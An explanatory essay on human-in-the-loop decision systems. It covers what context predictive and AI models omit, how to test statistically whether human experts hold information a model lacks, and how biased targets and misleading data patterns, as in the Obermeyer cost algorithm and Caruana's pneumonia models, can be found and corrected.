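# Human-in-the-loop systems as a way to supply context that AI models lack

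## What a model leaves out and who can supply it

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person's input can change what an AI model learns, what it outputs or what happens to the output. A radiologist who labels scans for a training set works in such a system, and so does a duty officer who checks an alarm before anyone acts on it. Organisations put people in the loop for several reasons, including legal accountability and access to information. A model works from selected data about part of the world, and a person may know facts missing from that data. Context here means facts, purposes or constraints that bear on a decision but are absent from a model's training or its current input. Private information is context that a person has about a case and the model does not.

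The classic example comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer has good reason for an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The formula may still be a good one, because broken legs are so rare that its designer had little reason to include a variable for them, and past data would hold too few cases to estimate the effect.

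Most of Meehl's evidence favoured formulas over human judgement, and he did not conclude that observers should override formulas freely. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 studies. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinician or better, though the clinicians often had more information. At the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 freshmen from two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but their predictions were not significantly better. By the time Meehl wrote a new preface in 1996, the tally had grown to 136 studies, of which no more than 5 per cent favoured the clinician. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners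 and also found statistical methods more accurate, with a 13 per cent gain in accuracy in their most stringent sample.

These results don't refute the broken-leg case, because a study of ordinary cases contains few such exceptions. But they show that extra information often doesn't improve a person's predictions, so a designer has to test whether the people in a given job know anything that helps.

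### Why every model omits something

Someone who builds a predictive model chooses its input variables, the past examples it learns from and the quantity it predicts. The model's features, which are the input variables and learned patterns it uses, come from these choices. Information that the features don't capture cannot affect the prediction, however much it matters to the case.

The statistician Leonard Savage described this limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Bayesian decision theory, a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the act with the highest expected value. Savage held that the theory is valid only in a "small world". Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you can't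 cross until you come to them.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies the distinction to AI-assisted decisions and separates three conditions. Under risk, the decision maker knows all the future states and their consequences. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown but in principle knowable. Under uncertainty, it may be impossible to describe even the current situation fully. Small worlds contain only risk and ambiguity. The cinema formula treats the man's evening as a small world. It assigns no probability to the broken leg because its list of possible states doesn't include one.

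Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a program works on descriptions of the world, and that every description keeps some details and discards others. A program that sets drug doses would use a patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. It has to discard most details, because a program that tried to represent everything would never finish its work. But the drug enters an actual body, where details the program discarded can still matter. Similarly, some traffic lights detect waiting cars with metal sensors under the road, and a cyclist can be stuck at a red light because a bicycle contains too little iron.

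Smith's main point is that a program's relation to its designers' model of the world is different from that model's relation to the world, though people tend to confuse the two. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof can't show that the model fits the world, because the specification also describes the model rather than the world.

Smith's central example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) confirms the episode, citing a 1975 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and adds that the people concerned quickly understood the report to be false. According to Wright's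 *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), nobody had considered the problem when designing the system, and scientists had a reliable fix within weeks. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would probably not have exposed the fault, since whoever wrote the specification would have had no more reason to think of the moon than the programmers did.

Accounts differ on how people recognized the alarm as false. Smith credits common sense at a hastily convened conference: international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Thompson writes in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that a Canadian air marshal ran a check that took 15 to 20 minutes. Wright notes that people calmly checked the alarm in some versions and came close to panic in others. The alarm and its cause are well attested, but the claim that political knowledge helped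 people dismiss it rests on Smith's account, which draws on newspaper stories.

Smith thought that people also reason with partial models. He wrote that a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should make us as uneasy as a computer with the same task. By his argument, adding a person helps when the person's model leaves out different things from the machine's and there is time for the person to supply what the machine lacks.

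The idea of a model as a subset of the world fits a two-variable formula better than it fits a large language model, which developers train on an enormous body of text. A language model may well have more general knowledge of drug interactions than the physician who consults it, but it lacks the facts of the patient's case unless its input includes them. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Communications of the ACM column that predates current systems, said that a trained neural network could adapt to a new situation only through retraining. That no longer holds for language models, which can respond to a new situation without retraining if someone describes it to them.

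Better models will narrow these gaps but not close them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, within a formally defined class of agents, any agent that can generalise across many tasks must have learned a model of its environment. Such an agent can therefore generalise only as far as it can learn how the world works. The openness of real systems, confounding and limited data all restrict that learning. The paper applies this limit to both natural and artificial agents.

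### Five kinds of missing context

Some context was never recorded. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who can see a patient's physical condition, which is hard to put into a form a machine can use. Much of what people know about their own workplace is also unrecorded, because they find it too obvious to write down.

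Other context is recorded, but the model does not receive it. Khrushchev's visit to New York was public knowledge in October 1960, but the warning system had no input for the movements of Soviet leaders.

The world can also change after training. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) lists forecasting shipping costs among the tasks that suit automation, with a manager on hand to correct mistakes and add context. If a port closes, a manager who hears of it knows that last year's prices are now a poor guide to next week's, while the model keeps applying the old pattern.

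A model can also lack information about people's purposes and values. Rastogi and colleagues note that bankers who decide on loans may care about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that decision theory does not specify what a decision maker, human or machine, should want to optimise, so this gap cannot be filled by calculation. People also leave out purposes that seem too obvious to mention. Smith imagines a programmer who asks for two numbers whose product is 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, which meets the specification because the programmer forgot to rule it out.

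The last kind is a wrong target. Developers often cannot measure what users care about, so they train the model on a measurable proxy instead. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that hospitals used to judge patients' need for care. The tool actually predicted the cost of their care, which contributed to worse decisions about care for Black patients than for white patients. Fixing such a tool requires someone to notice that cost differs from need. An extra fact about one patient would not be enough, because the error affects all the tool's predictions.

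A single fact can move between these kinds. On the evening the man breaks his leg, there may be no record of it. By the next morning a hospital has one, but the formula that predicts his cinema visits isn't connected to the hospital's records.

### Who has the missing fact

A designer can tell from the kind of context why a fact is missing, but also needs to know who has it. Rastogi and colleagues treat the information available to the person (H) and to the model (M) as two sets that may overlap. Any fact that matters to a decision is then available to the person only, the model only, both, or neither.

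Most of the table comes from an example by Natarajan and colleagues. A physician treats a diabetic patient for a knee injury and prescribes steroid tablets for the pain. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because the patient has diabetes. She may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain is important, or she may reply that the patient never mentioned the diabetes, and change the prescription. The allergy in the last row is an invented addition to their example.

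| Who has the fact | Example | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The person only (in H, outside M) | The patient is in acute pain | Ask the physician, or find a way to record it |
| The AI only (in M, outside H) | The diabetes, which the patient did not mention | Show it to the physician |
| Both (in H and M) | The knee injury | Avoid counting it twice |
| Neither (outside H and M) | An allergy that nobody has tested for | Run a test, or delay the decision |

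If a physician and an AI system agree because both have read the same note, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and treating their opinions as independent would count the note twice.

People usually hope that a joint system will achieve complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This is most plausible when one has facts the other lacks, although Rastogi and colleagues observe that it can also happen when the two process the same facts differently. They criticize many experiments for giving people and models identical information, or for assigning expert tasks to untrained crowdworkers. Poor results from such studies are weak evidence about hospital wards or courtrooms, where people do have information the model lacks.

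No human role can supply facts that neither the model nor the people involved have. A reviewer who lacks the fact can only add confidence or doubt. Doubt may still be useful, as the 1960 alarm suggests. When the warning came in, the system had no information about the echo from the moon, and neither did the officers on duty. If Smith's account is right, the officers did know where Khrushchev was, which gave them grounds to distrust the warning before anyone could explain it. Finding the explanation required an investigation, which takes time. For nuclear weapons, Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the systems down.

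### Where people can add context

People can supply context at four points, and the best point depends largely on the kind of context. During training, they can label examples, choose features or state rules the model must follow. Natarajan and colleagues trace this practice to John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959, a proposal for a program that people could instruct. Training is the best time to correct a wrong target or a lasting bias in the data, because the correction then applies to every later case.

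A fact about one case belongs in the input. A physician who tells the system about her patient's pain adds context before the model gives its next answer. How much she adds depends partly on elicitation, the way someone asks for the information, including the wording and form of the question. A box for "other comments" will collect different facts than a direct question about pain.

People can also override a model's output or ask for more evidence before the output is used. This final check is the most familiar human role, but it is often weak because reviewers have little time and are prone to automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves.

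After the outcome, people can report what went wrong so that developers can change the system. The radar engineers did this within weeks of the moonrise. Smith lists what such learning requires: adequate senses, the ability to assess what they detect, the means to revise the model, and the chance to survive small mistakes. Thompson bases an argument on the last condition. If a billing program sends out a demand for £0.00, someone will apologise and fix the rule. But nobody gets to fix a system that launches missiles on warning after it has launched them by mistake. Simulation is a poor substitute for live testing, because the people who write the simulation work from the same incomplete list of situations as the people who design the system.

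Natarajan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems in which the AI decides and people guide it. They call a system in which the person decides "AI-in-the-loop". The broader definition given at the outset covers both, but the distinction matters in practice. When the AI decides, the designer has to judge how much to trust the people who advise it. When a person decides, the system's reasoning has to be clear enough for that person to weigh it, and its accuracy alone is weak evidence that patients end up healthier.

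### Giving the model the data directly

All of this assumes that a person should supply the missing fact. The main alternative is to connect the model to records, sensors or a search engine, and to ask people only for what remains. This approach has considerable merit, because nobody needs to notice, remember and type in a fact that is already in a database.

A later false missile warning supports this view. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip caused a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, to report 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. The National Security Archive explains that commanders could call off further action because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. People compared the computer's report with the sensor readings, but a machine could have done that too. However, connecting systems can also introduce errors. In November 1979, test software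 that simulated a Soviet attack fed into NORAD's live warning display, and nobody could later reproduce exactly how it happened.

Thompson doubted that designers could ever connect a system to everything it needs, because they would have to list in advance every circumstance that might affect a judgement. That objection is somewhat weaker now. A language-model agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as search, can write its own queries during a task, so its designers need not foresee each one. Such an agent, when assessing a missile alarm, could look up where the Soviet leader was. It would still have to treat his whereabouts as relevant, and the news would have to be accurate and current.

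Access to more data helps less with the other kinds of missing context. A search cannot find what nobody has recorded. More data does not correct a model's wrong target, and may only help the model predict the wrong quantity more accurately. An agent can learn some of what people want from a policy or a user's old messages, but people often decide what they want only when they face the case. Natarajan and colleagues expect even foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, to remain "reactive rather than truly collaborative partners" without an understanding of a user's goals, beliefs and uncertainties. An agent can learn some facts only by acting and watching the result. *General agents contain world models* concludes that agents will need to do some learning on the job, which is limited by how fast they can interact with their environment.

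A designer can therefore check, for each missing fact, whether a reliable record exists and can reach the model before the decision. If so, a data connection will usually work better than relying on a busy person. If not, someone has to supply the fact, but that person need not make the whole prediction. In one study that Meehl described, skilled readers of case interviews rated a set of specific factors, and a crude index built from their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the outcome in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity. The readers made useful observations but combined them poorly, which favours asking people for observations and combining them with a formula, wherever there are enough past cases to fit one. There are too few for the broken leg, so the observer has to judge how much it matters.

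## Find out whether people know something the model does not

A designer can begin by listing everything the model receives about a case beside everything an expert consults for the same case. The model's documentation usually lists its inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for instance, estimates the risk to a patient who arrives at an emergency room with bleeding in the digestive tract. It uses nine facts: sex, pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin, urea in the blood, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score leaves out blood thinners, although they make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask the patient about blood thinners, which the electronic record may not mention, especially if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

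The expert's side takes more work because people forget to mention what seems obvious to them, so it is better to watch them and note which records they open, what they ask and whom they phone. Their written notes help too. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk of failing. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and added 1,888 free-form comments. The researchers sorted the comments by topic and found many facts that the university's administrative data lacked, including money troubles and personal circumstances. One student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

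For the bleeding patients, part of an inventory might look like this. The last column is a suggestion, not something the hospitals did.

| Fact | What the score receives | What the doctor has | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | A step on a six-point scale | The exact reading | Give a model the exact reading |
| Blood thinners | Nothing | The patient's answer | Ask every patient and record the answer |
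| How ill the patient looks | Nothing | A direct examination | Ask the doctor for a rating |

An inventory shows that people have extra facts, but not whether those facts improve their judgement. The Minnesota counsellors' extra facts did not improve theirs. To test this, a designer needs records of what people judged and what happened afterwards.

### Compare cases that look the same to the model

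A person can know something the model does not and still predict less accurately overall, so comparing their accuracy with the model's can give the wrong answer. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus some noise. The model receives only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The model can be much more accurate than this expert, yet the expert's predictions contain information about U that no model trained on X alone could supply.

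Their solution is to compare only cases that are identical in the data the model uses. Suppose that 200 patients have the same recorded features and that a model gives each of them a 30 per cent risk of readmission. Doctors flag 40 of the patients as a concern, and 24 of those 40 return to hospital (60 per cent). Of the other 160, 36 return (22.5 per cent). The model's score is correct for the group as a whole, since 60 of the 200 return, but it does not distinguish between the patients. Random flags would have picked out about 12 returning patients rather than 24, so the doctors' flags contain information that the score lacks.

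The test's null hypothesis is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that once the features X are known, the expert's judgement Ŷ provides no further information about the outcome Y. If the data contradict this, the expert must be using something outside X. The designer doesn't have to choose an algorithm to compare the expert with, because every algorithm that uses only X must give the same prediction for cases with identical features.

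Real data rarely contain 200 identical patients, so Alur and colleagues work with pairs. For example, two patients might have the same features. The doctor admits one, who then has a serious bleed, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the two decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If the doctor had no information beyond the features, the swapped decisions would have been just as likely as the real ones.

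The procedure applies this idea to many pairs at once. For each pair, a computer swaps the two decisions with a probability of one half. It then counts the errors in the altered dataset and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of altered datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties settled at random and a small correction for the limited number of repetitions. A low p-value means the doctors would seldom have done so well by luck.

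The researchers ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with this kind of bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, though only about 42 per cent had an adverse outcome, and only 55 per cent of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been correct for 66 per cent of patients. It would have admitted 97 per cent of those who needed it, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent. A hospital looking only at these figures might have automated the decision.

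The paired test gave a different picture:

| Pairs compared | Pairs in which a swap changes the number of errors | Pairs in which it adds errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The patients in each pair had identical features, except in the last row, where 265 of the pairs were only close matches.

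A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes, which was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and sent the other one home.

This is strong evidence that the doctors used information outside the score's nine inputs, but weaker evidence that the hospital needs a doctor to supply it. The score reduces haemoglobin to a six-point scale, so two patients can match even though their laboratory readings differ. A doctor who looks at the reading has an advantage, but a better model could easily use the reading too. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the features. Still, a designer should run the test on everything the organisation could feed to a model, not only the current model's inputs.

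### When hardly any cases are identical

Exact matching soon leaves few cases in each group. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine inputs into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Groups that small can show that doctors add information on average, but they cannot reliably show which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion, because some of the 669 comparisons will look impressive by chance. The problem is worse with X-rays, since no two images are the same.

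Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable". The designer first chooses a class of models, such as all those that the organisation could realistically build. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model f in it,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. In words, no model's predictions are more than weakly related to the outcomes inside the group. The patients may differ in many recorded ways, as long as no available model can use the differences to tell who is at risk. If human judgements still predict outcomes within the group, people are adding something that those models cannot.

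For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with at most three levels of questions, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. In a separate sample of 724 patients, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within these larger groups.

The X-ray study used eight leading models and 500 chest images, and Alur and colleagues concentrated on atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists performed about as well as the models. But in 148 of the images (29.6 per cent), every model reported a collapse, so the models were wrong about every healthy lung in this group. The radiologists recognised between 19 and 48 per cent of the healthy lungs in this group, but missed between 7 and 27 per cent of the real collapses.

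These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the models did, so their advantage must have come from reading the image differently, not from private information about the patient. The correct answers also came from a vote among five other radiologists, which may favour whatever habits radiologists share. So a positive result in this version of the test could mean either that people have facts the models lack or that they make better use of the same facts. In the second case, a stronger model could remove their advantage. When the features match exactly, only the first explanation remains.

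### Measure how much the information adds

A p-value indicates how sure a designer can be that people know something extra, but not how much it is worth. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure the worth as information gain. They imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how often each signal goes with each outcome and always picks the best decision. R(V) is the average payoff that this decision maker can achieve with a set of signals V. The information gain of a signal A over a signal B is then

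γ(A; B) = R(A and B together) − R(B).

B can be a decision that someone has already made. The gain is then the most that A could add to that decision.

In the readmission example, let the payoff be 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability. With the score alone, the best prediction is 30 per cent for everyone, and the average payoff is 0.79. With the score and the flag, the best predictions are 60 per cent for flagged patients and 22.5 per cent for the rest, and the average payoff rises to 0.8125. The doctors' flag therefore has an information gain of 0.0225 over the score.

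The result depends on the payoff, which should reflect the actual decision. Suppose the hospital's only choice is whether to send a nurse to the patient's home, and a visit is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 65 per cent. The risk is 60 per cent for flagged patients and 22.5 per cent for the others, so the flag would never change the decision and its information gain would be zero. If a visit were worthwhile above 50 per cent, the hospital would send nurses to 40 flagged patients it would not have visited based on the score alone.

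People can have information the model lacks and still improve its average accuracy only slightly. The doctors' decisions carried such information, but when Alur and colleagues added them to predictions for the seven groups of bleeding patients, the mean squared error across all the patients fell only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The measure can also find signals that people overlook. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, with and without predictions from a computer vision model. Of the seven video properties they examined, which included blur and darkness, a flickering face had the largest information gain over the unaided participants' judgements and the smallest over the model's. This means the model was already using the flicker, which people mostly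 were not.

A low gain can mean either that the decision already reflects the signal or that the signal is useless. Some signals are useless alone but valuable together, like two halves of a password. Guo and colleagues account for this with the Shapley value, which averages a signal's contribution over every combination of the other signals. The method covers only measured signals, and because it assumes an ideal decision maker, it gives an upper limit on what real people would gain.

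### An experiment with house prices

The studies above infer from past decisions that people had extra information. An experimenter can instead give information to some people and withhold it from others. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues did this with house prices in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They trained a model on listings from a set of 15,474 houses, using the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The model never received the photographs.

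They recruited 120 people online and analysed the answers of 101. All the participants saw the same facts as the model, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of each house. After a tutorial and two practice houses, each participant valued 15 houses. They gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's estimate with a range to show its uncertainty, and then gave a final figure. The average listing price in the full dataset was $703,120. The average errors were as follows:

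| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The photograph contained useful information, since it cut people's own errors by a fifth. But people with the photograph were still less accurate than the model without it. They did significantly better than the model alone only when they had both the photograph and the model's estimate. People who had the estimate but no photograph improved on the model by about $3,000, which could easily have been chance.

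Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much participants could have improved on the model's estimates. Participants with photographs could have reduced the model's average error by $61,970 by keeping their own estimate whenever it was better and using the model's otherwise. They achieved $27,860 of this reduction, or 45 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the group without photographs. But they also added $12,789 of error, mainly by making good model estimates worse, so the net reduction was $15,071.

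The participants were not professional valuers, and they judged only 15 houses. The gap in information was also artificial, since a developer could now give the photographs to a model that accepts images. But the experiment does establish that seeing the photographs caused the improvement, because the researchers chose at random who would see them.

### What can mislead the test

Organisations often observe outcomes only for the cases that someone selected, which is known as the selective labels problem. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans, so it can't compare them with approved applicants who looked the same on paper. If it counts every rejected applicant as a default avoided, every rejection will seem correct by definition. The bleeding study reduced the problem in two ways. The researchers could see whether patients who went home came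 back later. And a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, so emergency doctors were less able to influence whether their own predictions came true.

Failing to find private information in a small sample is little reason to conclude that people have none. With 100 pairs of bleeding patients, the p-value was 0.061, which many researchers would report as no effect, but with 250 pairs the test clearly detected the same doctors' private information. Looser matching provides more pairs, but it can make doctors appear to have private information when they don't. If two paired patients differ slightly in their recorded features, the doctor may be responding to that difference, which is also available to the model.

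The hardest problem arises when acting on a human judgement changes the outcome. If a nurse telephoned each of the 40 flagged patients and the calls prevented 15 of the 24 readmissions, nine patients would still return, or 22.5 per cent, the same rate as among unflagged patients. The test would show no difference between the groups, even though the doctors had identified the right people and the calls had worked. Where it is safe, a designer can avoid this by collecting judgements during a trial period in which nobody acts on them.

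College advisers try to change outcomes, so Schechtman and colleagues had to adapt the test. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a circumstance missing from the algorithm's data, and that circumstance made the action more helpful. The timetable with nearby classrooms would qualify. They prove that nobody can establish all three conditions from records of features, actions and outcomes alone, because different causal relationships can produce identical records. For example, an adviser might give the most help to students in a family crisis. Those students could still get low grades, so the help would look harmful in the records even though it raised their grades.

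The records can show whether actions and later outcomes are related among students with similar features. Expertly targeted actions produce such a relation unless effects cancel exactly, but other actions can produce it too. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention available to advisers showed this relation. From this the researchers estimate that about two in three of the interventions advisers made were "plausibly" expertly targeted. This figure is better read as an upper limit than as a measurement, though the advisers' comments support it by showing that they did act on facts missing from the data. The university's randomised trial found higher graduation rates among students in the advising programme, but it tested the programme as a whole and could not separate the effect of the advisers' knowledge from that of the alerts.

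### Before acting on the result

Information can predict an outcome and still be unfair to use. A doctor's flag may predict readmission because it reflects a patient's poverty. It may be fair to use that flag to arrange extra help at home, but not to refuse an operation. In the deepfake study, Guo and colleagues report that participants' judgements depended more than the model's on whether a dark-skinned person appeared in the video. A designer therefore needs to find out what people base their judgements on before building those judgements into a system.

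A positive result also does not mean that people will make good use of what they know. The participants who saw house photographs achieved less than half of the available improvement. Testing whether a system performs better with a person in it requires a separate comparison of complete systems.

A negative result from a large and suitable sample supports automating the prediction, or at least limiting overrides. Alur and colleagues caution against reading such a result as a recommendation to automate, since there may be other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as accountability.

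After a positive result, the designer can go back to the inventory to look for the fact responsible. A hospital could start asking every bleeding patient about blood thinners, add the answer to the recorded features and repeat the test. If doctors could no longer tell matching patients apart, and the sample was large enough to detect it if they could, the hospital would have a good case for collecting that one answer instead of a doctor's overall opinion.

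## Correct biased data, targets and features

Recording one more fact, such as a patient's use of blood thinners, helps only if the rest of the model is sound. A model may predict the wrong quantity, its data may misrepresent the risk, or it may rely on features unrelated to the task. The target comes first, because changing it can change which data and features matter.

### Change the target

Many American health systems have programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to study the tool mentioned earlier that predicted cost in place of need. The algorithm used a year of insurance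 claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost is a biased proxy target for illness. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but patients generate costs only when they receive care. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some patients from care, for example through transport problems or the demands of work and children, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system may also contribute. Because of this gap in cost, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

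At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. But their costs were about the same. At the median score, they were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little sign of bias.

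To notice the fault, someone had to know what the programme was for. Such programmes mainly prevent the crises that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on some other services, such as primary care. Total cost is therefore a questionable target even for a hospital that wants to save money. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

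| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so an insurer concerned only with spending might prefer the original target.

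The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a target that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training method, this target reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent.

Doctors at the hospital could have corrected the original scores, because they considered many of the patients individually. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the doctors'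 judgement, but they suggest that doctors who see one patient at a time are unlikely to make up for a wrong target.

A new target can fail in the same way as the old one. A count of recorded conditions would miss any undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from the programme, which may be wrong. Similarly, policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring algorithms may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice.

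### Find patterns that come from past treatment

A model with the right target can still learn a misleading pattern from its data. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home, without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

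Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still rejected the networks because, although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they had no way to find similar problems that the rules hadn't exposed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually intensive treatment.

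Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. They also included a few contributions from pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a graph of how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for two features together. A doctor can see from the asthma graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and can ask why. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy on this problem.

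The graphs exposed other suspicious patterns. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients sought help sooner or received more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list, and notes that nobody recognised these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based program had not produced rules about them. The strange shape of the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which the database used for any rate that was normal or had not been measured. Explaining the asthma and heart-rate graphs requires people who know how hospitals treat asthma and how staff fill in the records.

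Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. Someone can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion is simpler but may not go far enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's other features give log-odds of −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk. The asthma term subtracts 0.5, which lowers the risk to 6 per cent. Deleting the term restores the 10 per cent figure, but if asthma adds 0.5 when patients don't go to intensive care, the correct figure is 15 per cent. A hospital that admits patients whose risk is above 12 per cent would still send this patient home after the deletion.

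Redrawing the graph is difficult for a different reason, which is that the data contain little information on what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. Hospitals can't ethically withhold that care to find out. Doctors have to estimate the effect from other evidence, and the designer should record that the estimate is a judgement.

Deletion can also fail if developers then retrain the model. Asthmatic patients often wheeze, and wheezing is another feature in the data, so a retrained model could assign the lower risk to wheezing instead. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change in this way whenever someone removes a correlated feature.

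Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the original model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repairs before anyone used it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals now give, which for asthmatic patients includes intensive care.

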